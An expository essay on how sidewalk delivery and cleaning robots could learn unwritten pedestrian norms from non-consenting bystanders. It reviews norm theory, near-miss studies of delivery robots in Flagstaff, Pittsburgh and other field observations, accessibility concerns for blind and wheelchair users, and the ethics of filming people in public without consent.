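# Learning Unwritten Social Norms from Bystanders Who Never Agreed to Take Part

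## Who the bystanders are and what an unwritten norm is

Delivery robots are small wheeled vehicles that carry food and groceries along the pavement from a shop to a customer. Companies run them in parts of Europe, the United States and South Korea. The robots move among people who already have rules for getting past one another, few of which are written down. Getting a machine to learn these rules from people who never agreed to take part is a problem for both robotics and the social science of norms. It is also a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, because software agents encounter unwritten rules too.

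An ordinary trip shows the difficulty. A customer orders coffee through a phone app, a café worker puts the cups in the robot's box and shuts the lid, and the robot sets off. (The robots filmed in Milton Keynes and Northampton for *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) are knee-high and weigh about 35 kilograms.) Partway there, it reaches two people who have stopped to talk, one by the wall and one by the kerb. The gap between them is just wide enough for it to fit through.

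A pedestrian who met a group of people would probably go around them, wait, or murmur an apology. Sociologists noticed decades ago that pedestrians avoid walking through a group who are walking together, and experimenters have since studied the gap between people who are talking. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) returns to the sociologists' observation in a video study of cleaning robots at a European airport. The robots were technically proficient but still disrupted the order of the airport, partly because they could not tell who was with whom.

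The customer's order specifies only the goods and the drop-off point, so it doesn't help here. The customer can see only the app until the robot arrives and will never learn that the two people were there.

### Users, operators and bystanders

The customer is the *user*, the person whose request the robot is carrying out. The company that deploys the robot and is responsible for it is the *operator*. The two people talking are *bystanders* because the robot affects them, but they are neither its user nor its operator and did not seek the encounter. These are roles, so the same person can be a user one day and a bystander the next. Some people are harder to classify. Pelikan and colleagues count the café worker as a secondary user, which seems right, since loading the robot is part of the job. A window cleaner who has to stop work to let the robot by is a bystander, even if this happens often.

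Software agents have bystanders too. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) mention AI agents that browse public discussion boards for solutions to problems. The regulars on such a board did not invite the agent, and they have their own ideas about who deserves an answer.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2020) called bystanders "incidentally copresent persons", or InCoPs, in *The Forgotten in HRI*, a workshop proposal that used delivery robots in cities as its working example. Human-robot interaction research had no accepted term for them before that, according to the organisers of a later workshop, IEEE RO-MAN's *SIERA24* (2024).

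Researchers neglected bystanders largely because they worked mostly in laboratories, where everyone in the room has come to deal with the robot. *Configuring Humans* (Lee, Cheon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies from the field's main conference from 2006 to 2021. More than half of the studies treated people as interchangeable subjects from whom one could learn about human nature in general. Another group treated them as users in a particular setting, and only the remainder looked at people as social actors with ties to one another.

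Theory also focused on users. The standard model of technology acceptance predicts whether people will use a thing from how useful and how easy they find it, so it has little application to someone who will never use it. Abrams and colleagues proposed "existence acceptance", a bystander's passive approval of a robot's presence. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, measured it for a cleaning robot among 345 people in Germany and Japan, and found fairly high averages of 5.74 and 5.44 on a seven-point scale. But the respondents had only looked at a still picture and answered one question about having such robots in their city, so the figures don't show where a robot may drive once it is there.

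Pelikan and colleagues object to the word "incidental" because people on a street are incidental only from the designer's point of view. They are there on their own business, such as restocking a restaurant or shopping with friends, and the robot enters their space. Pelikan and colleagues are also wary of "bystander", since a fixed label hides how people's roles shift from moment to moment. The objection is fair, and *Beyond the User* (Dobrosovestnova, Babel and Pelikan, 2025) draws finer distinctions between people who meet a robot as part of a service, people who share the street with it, and people for whom it is a matter of public debate. Still, "bystander" identifies what makes the problem hard, which is that these people never agreed to take part. MassRobotics' *Public-Facing Robots in Shared Spaces*, the summary of a 2025 workshop of officials, companies and standards bodies, makes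 a similar point about regulation, noting that most existing rules treat robots as products, vehicles or pilots, and that none of those categories covers a machine operating among "non-consenting members of the public".

### Norms, habits, conventions and laws

An *unwritten norm* is a shared expectation about permissible behaviour, maintained by people's reactions rather than by a written rule. A *sanction* is any reaction that marks behaviour as wrong, from a frown to a complaint or a fine. If people on a street expect others not to walk between two people who are talking, and give a hard look to anyone who does, that expectation is a norm. Many other regularities in behaviour look similar to an outside observer.

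Habits are the easiest to confuse with norms. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does and would keep doing whatever the neighbours did. Similarly, most walkers might keep to the shady side of a pavement in summer. A robot that counted footsteps would find a strong pattern, but nobody would mind if it took the sunny side.

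A convention, such as which side to pass on, depends on what other people do. Two walkers who meet head-on both want to get by, and either side will do as long as their choices match. Bicchieri describes this as a coordination game, in which a person loses nothing by following the rule because they want to do what others do. On her account, social norms apply where interests conflict. Cutting between two people who are talking is quicker for the walker but a nuisance for them, so the walker can gain by breaking the rule. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) instead distinguishes norms from conventions by sanctions, which people expect for breaking a norm but not for breaking a mere convention.

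The two tests can give different answers. Bicchieri classes rules of etiquette as conventions, and many people would consider it etiquette not to walk between people who are talking. For a robot, the practical difference is how easily it can detect a mistake. Passing on the wrong side leads to a near-collision or an awkward shuffle, which sensors can pick up, but driving between people who are talking may leave no physical trace.

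Laws and norms have different origins. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) call an order legal when an identifiable body has deliberately chosen its content, whereas the content of a norm emerges from people's dealings with one another. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) recounts that in September 2022 a delivery robot hesitated and then drove past police tape into a crime scene. The error was bad but easy to describe. Somebody had put the tape there on purpose, and an engineer can add police tape to the list of things a robot must detect, but no such marker tells a robot not to pass between two people who are chatting.

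### Expectations or punishments

Bicchieri's account of what sustains a norm differs from Hadfield and Weingast's, and the difference affects what a robot would have to learn.

Bicchieri defines norms in terms of conditional preferences. *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, by Bicchieri and Sontuoso, describes the two beliefs a person must hold to prefer following a rule: an empirical belief that others will follow it, and a normative expectation, which is the belief that others think one ought to follow it. A walker goes around two people who are talking because she thinks that people generally do and that they would hold it against her if she didn't. In a festival crowd where everyone is squeezing past everyone else, she no longer has this preference, even though her character hasn't changed.

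So neither conduct nor private opinion settles whether a norm exists. Bicchieri cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A survey of the landlords' own attitudes would have missed at least the beginnings of a norm against such tenants, which a survey of what they expected of each other would have found.

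Hadfield and Weingast model punishment with a seller who has two buyers and can save money by skimping on a delivery to one of them. The seller loses more than it saved only if both buyers refuse to buy next time, so the threat works only when the buyer who was not cheated also joins in. That requires both buyers to count the same deliveries as wrong. Above all, then, the group needs a public classification of conduct as wrongful or not wrongful, and ordinary people supply the penalties.

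The 2011 model is about law, so an institution announces the classification. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, extend the idea to cases where nobody announces it and an outsider has to infer it from what people do freely, what they avoid and what they punish. Punishment here covers mockery, criticism and exclusion, including by third parties, such as a stranger across the road who tuts at the robot for splitting up somebody else's conversation.

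Researchers disagree most sharply over whether a norm needs sanctions. Bicchieri holds that some social norms are never enforced, while Hadfield and Weingast argue that penalties keep the pattern of behaviour stable. The second view has an obvious appeal for engineers, because sanctions happen in public, where a machine could notice them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can pick up an unfamiliar community's rules, uses this view in its definition of a norm. This view works less well for norms that everybody follows, because there are no violations and so no punishments to observe, and a camera cannot record the beliefs about other people's beliefs that sustain such norms. The Knight Institute essay partly allows for this and suggests asking members of the group what they consider acceptable. A robot that relies on sanctions alone will learn best the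 rules that people often break or that it breaks itself.

### What bystanders reveal without being asked

Bystanders' actions, reactions and complaints are all noisy evidence of their norms.

Bystanders' behavior is the most plentiful evidence of their norms. Anyone can watch how pedestrians queue, overtake and steer around one another. Prohibitions are harder to observe because when people follow them, the prohibited acts don't happen. Bicchieri gives the examples of staring at a passer-by and touching someone you hardly know during a conversation. An observer who doesn't know people's expectations cannot tell whether they avoid such acts because of a norm or for some other reason.

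The robot's own presence distorts the evidence further. Pelikan and colleagues filmed two people walking abreast who fell into single file and squeezed past a lamp post to let a robot by. Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025), in *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, also find that people do most of the work of coordinating when they follow, overtake or cross paths with robots. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) calls the resulting expectation that humans will yield "robot privilege". A robot that learned from such scenes might conclude that the local norm is to make way for robots. That would be a mistake, or at least premature, because people also step aside for a runaway shopping trolley. As Pelikan and colleagues note, accommodation does not imply acceptance. People may also apply different rules to robots than to each other. The fieldwork in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026)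 suggests that pedestrians cared more about keeping their distance from other humans than from the robots.

People's reactions can show whether a norm exists when behavior alone is ambiguous. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) imagine a visitor in a foreign cafeteria who sees a diner carry a tray to the far end of the room. The diner may be following a rule or may just like returning trays. A second diner leaves a tray on the table, which is evidence against a rule, but a third diner then scolds the second, which makes a rule seem likely.

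Few reactions are as explicit as a scolding. Wynn and colleagues point out that people mostly sanction others through silence, avoidance or exclusion, and these reactions give little information about which rule someone broke. The window cleaner in Pelikan's footage paused, made room, told the slow-moving robot to hurry up and gave it a small kick. The kick would look like vandalism in a still image, but in the video it looks more like impatience with someone who has accepted a courtesy and then dawdled. A robot would need a lot of context to tell the difference.

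People who complain can put the problem into words. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* quotes a shop owner who recalled standing in front of a robot: "it honked at me—it wanted me to move". The remark identifies the act and leaves little doubt about how it felt. It also fits a general pattern, since the same fieldwork found that the robots sounded horns and voice messages almost exclusively at people, and drove quietly round dogs, signs and boxes. But complaints arrive late, and only from people who care enough to complain and can find someone to complain to. The two people on the pavement will most likely move apart, let the robot through and resume their conversation, and the operator will hear nothing about it.

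### Three terms from machine learning

Engineers who want to turn this evidence into conduct rely on a few standard ideas.

A *reward function* gives the numerical score that an agent tries to maximise. For a delivery robot, it might add points for arriving promptly and subtract points for each sanction, which is roughly how Li and colleagues score the newcomer in NormGym.

*Imitation learning* trains a system to reproduce the actions of a demonstrator, such as a person who steers a robot through a crowd by remote control. The system doesn't need a score, but it may copy the demonstrator's quirks along with the norms.

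*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. A program that watched pedestrians walk around pairs of people talking could infer a penalty for walking between them, and a robot could then weigh that penalty on a street where nobody had shown it what to do.

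## Finding where robots and pedestrians come into conflict

Before engineers can teach a robot the local rules, somebody has to find out where it breaks them. Injury records don't help much with a small machine that moves at walking pace, because crashes are rare and partly a matter of chance, and people report them inconsistently. Researchers who study cyclist and pedestrian safety have long had the same difficulty, and many of them study near misses instead.

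### Timing a near miss

Researchers can grade a near miss by its *post-encroachment time*, the seconds between one traveller leaving a point on the path and another reaching it. The shorter the time, the closer the two came to colliding. In *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) adapted this measure from road traffic to the delivery robots at Northern Arizona University in Flagstaff.

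Cars keep to lanes, so a traffic engineer can mark the shared point in advance. People on a campus path wander, and the researchers had to find the point separately for each encounter. They outlined the stretch of path that a camera covered and looked for a robot and a person whose tracks crossed there within about five seconds of each other. The small area where the tracks crossed became the conflict zone. They noted when the earlier traveller left the zone and when the later one arrived, and subtracted:

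post-encroachment time = (later traveller's arrival) − (earlier traveller's departure)

Suppose a robot cuts across a footpath and its back wheels leave the conflict zone 14.0 seconds into the video. A student walking along the path enters the zone at 15.2 seconds, so the post-encroachment time is 15.2 − 14.0 = 1.2 seconds. Gehrke and colleagues would have rated this a dangerous conflict, as they did anything up to 1.5 seconds. If the student had slowed down and arrived at 16.5 seconds, the gap would have been 2.5 seconds, which they would have rated moderate. They called an interaction normal if the gap was above three seconds.

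They concede that these cut-offs, which come from earlier work on bicycles and motor vehicles, are "somewhat subjective and arbitrary". The word "dangerous" therefore implies less severe harm when applied to these robots. The Flagstaff robots travel at four miles an hour, or about 1.8 metres per second, so in the example the robot is about two metres past the spot when the student gets there 1.2 seconds later. A collision with it would leave her with a bruised shin, or perhaps cause a fall, rather than the serious injury she would suffer from a car. The researchers also didn't measure the time gaps between pedestrians. People on a busy path cross within a second or so of each other all the time, and without that comparison it is hard to say how far the robots depart from normal pedestrian behaviour.

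### Ten sites on a campus in Arizona

In March 2019, Northern Arizona University became the second American campus with a fleet of delivery robots, 30 six-wheeled machines run by Starship Technologies. Over five days in late September and early October 2021, Gehrke and colleagues filmed ten busy sites with cameras on poles about ten feet up, where few people would notice them. They reviewed the 187 hours of footage from mealtimes and class changes. Two people checked every clip with a robot in it. If their timings differed by less than a second, they kept the lower one. Otherwise, they watched the clip again together until they agreed. The team excluded encounters that a person had started on purpose.

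That left 201 unintended interactions, or about one per hour of video. The site counts average about four robots every 15 minutes, which implies roughly 3,000 passes, so perhaps one pass in fifteen led to an interaction. Nine of the 201 involved people on e-scooters or similar vehicles. The other 192 break down as follows.

| Rating | Post-encroachment time | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
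| Dangerous | 1.5 seconds or less | 38 | 2 |
| Moderate | over 1.5 and up to 3 seconds | 54 | 12 |
| Normal | over 3 and up to 5 seconds | 77 | 9 |

Twelve of the 40 dangerous conflicts, all with pedestrians, had a time of zero. Northern Arizona University's *Got robot delivery?*, the press release about the study, says that this "means a collision occurred". But according to the video study itself, zero seconds means either a crash or a moment when the person's body was directly above the robot, as it would be if someone stepped over it. The study doesn't report how many of the twelve were crashes, so the footage contains at most twelve collisions and possibly far fewer.

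Pedestrians did most of the swerving. By the report's counts, 105 of the 169 pedestrians swerved, 56 carried on as they were, and only three stopped. The whole sample included about 70 complete stops, so the robots must have made most of them.

In ten of the cases labeled dangerous, the pedestrian reached the shared point before the robot, and all ten pedestrians swerved. In the other 28, the robot got there first, and half of the pedestrians did nothing. Gehrke and colleagues suggest that these people may not have noticed the robot, may have seen that it had already dodged, or may have judged that it wouldn't hit them. The same 1.2-second gap can therefore occur with a pedestrian who is at risk because she hasn't noticed the robot, or with one who has read its path correctly and is comfortable walking just behind it.

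To find out which factors were associated with worse ratings, the researchers fitted an ordered logit model, a regression for ranked outcomes in which each factor multiplies the odds of a worse rating by a fixed amount. The odds were nearly six times as high when the robot reached the conflict zone first (the coefficient is 1.75, and e^1.75 ≈ 5.8), though the confidence interval is wide, from just under 3 to nearly 13. The odds were about half as high when the robot and person were travelling in opposite directions, which the researchers attribute to people seeing the robot coming.

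The layout of the paths seems to have mattered more than the size of the crowd. Two sites had almost the same robot traffic, a little over two robots every 15 minutes. At one, a 19-foot-wide path with no intersections, the cameras recorded no interactions with pedestrians, though about 209 people walked by every 15 minutes. The other, an 11-foot-wide path with two intersections, had half as many walkers but 23 interactions. The worst site was nearly 21 feet wide but had three intersections, and it accounted for 14 of the 38 dangerous conflicts with pedestrians. Gehrke and colleagues therefore advise operators to run robots alongside the flow of walkers and avoid busy crossings, which they could do without learning anything about norms.

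Tan and Guan calibrated a simulation to the 201 interactions and ran it through 5,250 scenarios, with pavements from 1.8 to 4.2 metres wide, to help cities decide whether to give robots their own space. The interactions are a narrow basis for that decision because they came from one week on one campus, where most people are young and many order from the robots.

*Navigating Shared Space* (Marohn, 2025) offers a more recent but very small count from West Hollywood. Of 25 pedestrians who met delivery robots on the street, eleven veered, five stopped or slowed down, and nine made no noticeable change. Some of the paper's figures don't fit together (it elsewhere describes 64% of reactions as neutral), so only the broad pattern is worth much. Marohn found head-on approaches the most disruptive, which may well be compatible with the Flagstaff result, though the two look like opposites. A walker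 who sees a robot coming head-on has time to move early. Marohn counts that movement as a disruption, whereas the Flagstaff method scores the large gap it leaves favorably.

### What people on the campus paths said

In April 2022, Gehrke and colleagues asked people on the same campus how they felt about the robots. They collected 522 usable responses at the two student unions where the robots began their trips. Nearly all the respondents were between 18 and 24, and about three-quarters had ordered from the robots at least once.

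About 71% of people said they had changed their path because of a robot, yet 61% were comfortable sharing paths with robots when on foot and only 12% were uncomfortable. Comfort on foot was less common among those who had changed their path (57%) than among those who hadn't (73%). People were less comfortable as cyclists. Of the 268 who gave a rating as cyclists, 85 were uncomfortable and 75 were comfortable.

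The survey also included four five-second videos, shot from the viewpoint of a walker or a cyclist heading straight for a robot. The person dodged either about three seconds or about one second before they would have collided. Frequent customers, who ordered at least two or three times a month, were more comfortable with the walker's last-second dodge. Holding general attitudes to the robots constant, their odds of giving a higher comfort rating were about 1.4 times those of other respondents, though the interval only just excludes a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference. People who had changed their path for a robot were less comfortable with the same clip.

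Ordering from robots may make people more comfortable around them, or people who are already comfortable may order more. One survey isn't enough to tell which. Either way, an operator that asks its customers about sharing the pavement with robots will probably get more favorable answers than it would from other people who use the pavement. The Flagstaff survey may have missed some of the most frequent customers, because Gehrke and colleagues recruited people at dining locations and, as they point out, heavy users may prefer to have food delivered to where they live.

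### Conflicts that leave no time to measure

Post-encroachment time can only be calculated when two tracks cross. The two people chatting on the pavement in the opening example are standing still. If a robot drives between them, neither of them reaches the point it has just left, so there is no time gap to measure and the encounter doesn't enter the data. To find problems like this, researchers have to watch what happens and work out what the people were doing.

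Brown and colleagues looked for these conflicts by following two cleaning robots in an airport, one chest-high and the other hip-high, and recording six hours of video. They picked 40 episodes that had gone wrong, gone especially smoothly, or seemed particularly typical or odd, and transcribed 22 short clips moment by moment. Most of the trouble the robots caused did not involve collisions, which they nearly always avoided.

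Some conflicts concerned people's trajectories. A couple and a mother with her child were crossing a hall towards a robot that would probably have been out of their way if it had kept going. Instead, it stopped right in front of them. They stopped too, waited a few seconds and then split up to walk round it. The robot then set off again into the mother's new path, and she had to pull the child along almost at a run. Timing the encounter might capture its last second or two, but the conflict started earlier, when the robot stopped and nobody could interpret why. Vehicles that hesitate like this come up again in the discussion of acting before the norm is known.

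In another clip, three people are queuing at a café. The robot heads for the gap between the first and the second, and they shuffle apart to let it through. It stays put, turning its wheel from side to side, while all three stare at it. The second person widens the gap, but the robot eventually turns away and goes round the queue, and the third person has to step out of its way. People in a queue may be strangers, so a robot that could recognise only friends and families would still have got this wrong. It would need to know that these people were standing in an order that mattered to them.

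Conflicts also arose from how people were using a place. One robot went back and forth about a metre from the doors of a busy toilet, among people waiting for their companions, and then headed between a couple and the bags at their feet. The couple snatched the bags away. Another robot was cleaning an empty gate area when a plane began to unload, and it got stuck behind a luggage trolley in the stream of passengers until a cleaning supervisor drove it out. The floor itself had not changed, but any traveller would have known from the opening of the gate that a crowd was coming.

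Brown and colleagues give both sides of the argument over how much this matters. The robots were good enough in the sense that delays were short, people coped, and the airport regarded the robots as a success. But small frustrations add up, and more robots would cause more of them. The success was also partly due to the cleaners, who minded the robots and took over when they got too close to people. We can't tell from the study how often any of this happens, because the researchers chose clips that were instructive. They state that they weren't trying to evaluate the robots. Selection bias is a greater worry for work such as *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, which draws on videos the public had put online. People mostly post what strikes them as funny or alarming.

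Observers on foot can see more of the street than a camera pointed at a robot. In *Sharing the Sidewalk*, Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) observed a pilot that the city of Pittsburgh ran with the company Kiwibot in the second half of 2021. They spent 25 hours watching over 16 visits, sitting at café tables or walking nearby but never right behind a robot, so that nobody would connect them with it. They also interviewed eight passers-by. Up to three robots were out at a time, mostly on wide or quiet pavements and never in heavy rain or snow. About 1,400 trips were simulated and nine were real orders, but people on the street could not tell the difference.

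They saw disturbance spread from one person to another, but no collisions or near collisions. A woman walking two small dogs stopped to photograph a robot, and the dogs started barking and lunging. She pulled them back and stepped into the road to give the robot room. A cyclist swerved round her, and two people behind her slowed down. The riskiest moment in this episode was between the woman and the cyclist, so a measure of the timing between robots and people would have left it out.

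Children caused longer delays. A mother and four children gathered round a robot that had stopped for them, and they blocked the pavement for more than a minute while she tried to get the children moving again. The Arizona team would presumably have classed this encounter as intentional and removed it because the children wanted it, even though it would have blocked anyone who needed to get past.

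The pilot's own log records rougher encounters than the observers' notes do. It lists 17 incidents involving outsiders, some reported by residents who phoned the city's emergency and complaint lines. In seven, people kicked a robot, and in three, they flipped one over or threw it into a dumpster. One robot collided with a vehicle and another with a customer sitting at a café. The observers missed the café collision, which isn't surprising, since they watched for only 25 hours of a pilot that lasted about six months. The log doesn't mention the woman with the dogs, since few people would phone the city about that.

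This makes general reassurances hard to rely on. In Streetsblog SF's *Pedestrian Delivery Robots Have a Lot of the Same Challenges as Pedestrians* (2022), a researcher named Larco says a group of city pilots produced no "real challenges between pedestrians and robots" and mostly curiosity, though he adds that larger fleets or denser streets might change this. His assessment depends heavily on what counts as a challenge. In *Robots Among Us*, Alexander (2022) reports on Kiwibot's robots in San José and a nearby shopping mall in the same autumn as the Pittsburgh pilot. Her students watched for twelve hours and saw several close calls but no collisions. They also found that the robots stopped and started seemingly at random, and that people went around the robots far more often than the reverse. San José may have been riskier than Pittsburgh, or the two teams may have had different ideas of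 a close call. Post-encroachment time is useful here despite its gaps, because two teams that apply it to the same video should get nearly the same number.

### Blind pedestrians and wheelchair users

Most walkers can simply sidestep a robot, but the same encounter can be far more serious for someone who can't see it or can't step off the kerb. Counts of ordinary pedestrians provide little information about this, so the evidence comes mainly from interviews.

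Bhat and Zhao (2022) interviewed 17 legally blind people for *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*. Thirteen had little or no sight, and four had low vision. The researchers recruited them through the National Federation of the Blind in spring 2021 and spoke to each person by video call for an hour or more. The interviews also covered vacuum robots and drones. Only six of the 17 had come across a delivery robot on the pavement, and five of those six had found it confusing and worrying.

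One of them, a man of 79, was walking alone in downtown San Francisco when he heard something between bursts of traffic noise. Then his white cane touched a moving box, which stopped. He felt it with his hand and worked out that it was probably making a delivery. Afterwards he worried that his cane might miss the next one, because a moving object can slip between the cane's side-to-side sweeps. A woman with low vision could usually see the robots coming, but she walked into one when the sun was in her eyes.

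She was mainly afraid that a robot would break her cane, which would be a bigger problem for her than being hurt. To protect her, an engineer would have to consider the robot's distance from her cane as well as her body, because a gap that clears her legs may not clear the cane. Stopping the robot doesn't fully solve the problem either. A sighted person can easily avoid a robot that stops in front of them, but if it also goes quiet, a blind person loses the main warning that it is there.

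One participant didn't know whether her guide dog would walk into a robot. Another had heard of stalemates in which neither the dog nor the robot would move over. The stalemates are hearsay but plausible, since guide dogs have no training with delivery robots, and the dog and robot may each be waiting for the other to clear the way.

Interview participants considered delivery robots fairly safe, giving them an average score of 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for drones. But they had no shared rule for how to act around the robots. One woman said she didn't know whether to treat a robot like a car and wait for it. All the participants wanted robots to make a distinctive sound, though one pointed out that blind people already have to find their way by listening to everything else on the street. The Starship robots in Flagstaff chirp when they are close to someone, but Gehrke and colleagues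 warn that this may be too late for a wheelchair user moving faster than walking pace.

The main danger for wheelchair users is a blocked route. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), a study of how people with mobility disabilities and robotics practitioners might design such machines together, cites a case from earlier research by Bennett and colleagues. A delivery robot blocked a kerb cut, the short ramp between road and pavement, and a wheelchair user could not get off the street. Weinberg and colleagues mention a blocked kerb cut in an earlier robot pilot in Pittsburgh. The evidence is limited. According to Bhat and Zhao, only one person in the Bennett study, a power wheelchair user, described her own experience with delivery robots. Still, the case shows that a stationary robot can leave someone stranded in traffic.

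Post-encroachment time would understate the conflict in that case because it is measured from when the robot leaves the shared point, which excludes the time it spends blocking the ramp. If the robot sat there for two minutes and the wheelchair user rolled up the ramp four seconds after it left, the method would record four seconds and a normal interaction. If she gave up and went another way, it would record nothing.

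The one wheelchair user Weinberg and colleagues interviewed in Pittsburgh liked the robots. She and her carer had met one coming the other way on a pedestrian crossing and had stopped to see what it would do. She gave it five out of five for safety, because it stops when something is in its way and doesn't move again until the other party has moved. That policy is sensible on a crossing with room to pass, but at the foot of a ramp it could produce a deadlock, with the robot waiting for her to move while blocking her only way forward.

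The Pittsburgh researchers rarely saw disabled people near the robots and did no direct research with them. At public meetings they attended, members of the city and county's Task Force on Disabilities objected to a related rule that allowed up to an hour for someone to move an electric scooter blocking the pavement. The rule could leave people who never opted in to sharing the space unable to pass for that long. In San José, Alexander's students interviewed 26 residents and 13 representatives of community organisations, whose main worry was that robots would block the way for disabled people. None of them had seen or heard of this happening there.

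### People who stay away

Cameras and observers record only the people who turn up, so a pavement looks more peaceful if the robots have led some people to use other streets or go out less. The Pittsburgh team saw few disabled people, and street observation alone could not show why. Perhaps few disabled people lived along the routes, or perhaps some kept away from the robots. The pavements may also have already been too difficult for them. The city had found much of one neighbourhood impassable even for the robots, because of cracked or missing paving.

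The cameras in Flagstaff went up two and a half years after the robots arrived, by which time anyone inclined to change their habits would have done so. The survey there reached only people who came to the student unions. Bhat and Zhao recruited through an organisation, which can reach people who no longer use the street, but giving priority to volunteers who had met several kinds of robot made them less likely to find people who had avoided the robots. Complaints, such as those from Chicago residents discussed later in connection with permits, can come from people who have stopped using a street, but only if they are annoyed enough to write in.

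A city could learn more by counting the people who use a pavement before the robots arrive and again a year later, with separate counts for people using canes, wheelchairs and guide dogs. A drop would show that some people had stopped using the pavement but not why, so someone would have to find them and ask.

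## Deciding what may be recorded without consent

Most of the evidence about these conflicts comes from video of people who never agreed to appear in it, and a robot learning the norms of a whole city would need far more footage. University researchers have to justify such recording to an ethics board, but companies, whose robots film many more people, usually don't.

### Why researchers can't ask everyone

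On a busy path, there are too many people to ask each one for consent. In the Sydney field study in *Peek into the ‘White-Box’*, researchers filmed a mock delivery robot that kept getting stuck at a puddle. About 28 people a minute walked along one of the paths they chose, so if each request for consent took half a minute, fourteen researchers would have had to ask without a break. The team's estimates of foot traffic imply about 13,000 passes over the whole study, and the researchers did 45 interviews. They did not seek consent from people who only walked through the picture, but blurred their identifiable features.

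Asking for consent also changes what people do. If a student with a consent form steps in front of a woman who was about to walk round a robot, she will stop, so the researchers won't learn which way she would have gone. Posters would avoid the interruption, but Bu, Bremers and colleagues decided against them for a study in New York, described in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024), because they feared that posters would keep some people away and attract others who came only to see the robots.

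A signed consent form creates a privacy risk because it puts a name beside a recording that might otherwise have none. US research rules let a review board accept unsigned consent if the form would be the only record linking a person to the study and the main risk is a breach of confidentiality. Bu and colleagues relied on this rule and recorded people agreeing aloud. The argument is weaker for video than for an anonymous questionnaire because a face and a voice can also identify someone, but a list of names would make identification much easier.

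### The trash-barrel robots of New York

In 2022 and 2023, Bu and colleagues drove two trash barrels, one for recycling and one for landfill, around plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn. The barrels sat on motorised bases made from old hoverboards. They seemed to move by themselves, but two researchers sat nearby and steered them with small game controllers, an arrangement known as a Wizard of Oz study. At Astor Place in Manhattan, each barrel carried a 360-degree camera that recorded video and sound. People spotted these cameras at once, but most missed the two others high on a coffee-shop wall.

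In the United States, an ethics board (an institutional review board) can waive or alter informed consent under federal rules. The older version of the rule, which the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* sets out, has four conditions:

- The research poses no more than minimal risk, which means roughly the risk of daily life or a routine medical examination.
- The waiver will not harm people's rights or welfare.
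- The researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver.
- Where appropriate, people will get further relevant information afterwards.

The current version, which Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College gives its researchers, adds a condition that studies may use identifiable private information only if the work couldn't practicably be done with data that doesn't identify people. This condition may not apply to street video, because the rule mostly counts behaviour as private only where people can reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording.

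Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025), in *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, report that their board made the findings on risk, rights and practicability. The finding on risk seems right for most of the study, since the barrels stopped as soon as a driver let go of a button, or after a second without a signal. But when the team temporarily moved them to a triangular traffic island with a subway entrance in the middle, people complained that they were dangerous, so a finding on risk for one plaza may not hold for another. Practicability is a weak test here. Asking people for consent first would prompt them, so any study of unprompted behavior can pass it.

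When someone actively engaged with a barrel, an interviewer asked afterwards for spoken permission to use the video. Interviewers did not ask passers-by, and Bu and colleagues explain that researchers in public places don't usually ask them and that these encounters counted as trivial.

Asking for consent afterwards also biases the data. At Astor Place, the team analysed 274 interactions but interviewed only 65 individuals or groups, and people who disliked the robots tended to leave or refuse. Losing their reactions does the most harm to a system that learns norms, because those reactions show that a robot has done something wrong. If researchers kept only the footage that people approved afterwards, the robot would learn mostly from people who liked it.

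Bu and colleagues concede that someone could call the hidden drivers a form of deception. The problem became practical when bystanders talked with a driver without realizing it. The driver could not tell them the whole truth without spoiling the study, but claiming not to know who owned the robots would have been a lie. After consulting the university's ethics office, the team decided that drivers should say the robots belonged to a university study and offer to answer other questions later.

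The team's own results make the word "trivial" hard to accept. People asked whether the camera was recording and who else could see the video. They also treated the barrels differently depending on whether they thought they were looking at an art project, a commercial prototype or city equipment, so the team was withholding facts that mattered to them. A passer-by's encounter with a barrel may well be trivial, but the recording lasts, and other researchers can request the data.

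### Blurred faces and masked bodies

Even when a board lets researchers film people without asking, it may restrict what they publish. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (*ACME*, 2026) describe a dataset for training robots to move among people. Teams at eight sites in five countries recorded it under their own institutions' rules. George Mason University and Carnegie Mellon University left people unaltered in the footage. The National University of Singapore, the University of Michigan and Keio University blurred faces. The University of Extremadura in Spain, the University of Bonn and Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo, masked whole bodies. National law can't fully explain these differences, since the American universities came to different decisions, as did the two Japanese institutions.

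Unaltered video keeps all the visual information a learner could use but does nothing to protect the privacy of the people in it. Blurring faces hides expressions such as frowns, so a learner can see that someone stepped aside but not whether they minded. A mask over the whole body hides clothes, bags and gestures too. Marpally and colleagues note that anonymised images are difficult to use with standard vision models. To compensate, they publish a box and an outline for each person, along with the positions of points on the body such as joints.

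A learner could still work out from those points that two people were standing face to face. Annotators also labelled the stretches in which a robot passed a group in conversation, so the masked data still includes that information, but it doesn't include facial expressions. The program that found the people can also miss someone, and anyone it missed presumably has neither a label nor a mask.

Both European sites masked whole bodies, while two of the three American sites altered nothing. This could mislead anyone who compares countries, because a model trained on the video might mistake the effect of a mask for a difference in local behaviour. The overhead recordings are less likely to cause this error because the teams turned them into lists of coordinates. Researchers can use coordinates to study how fast people walk and how much room they leave, but not how people feel about it.

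### Company cameras and privacy law

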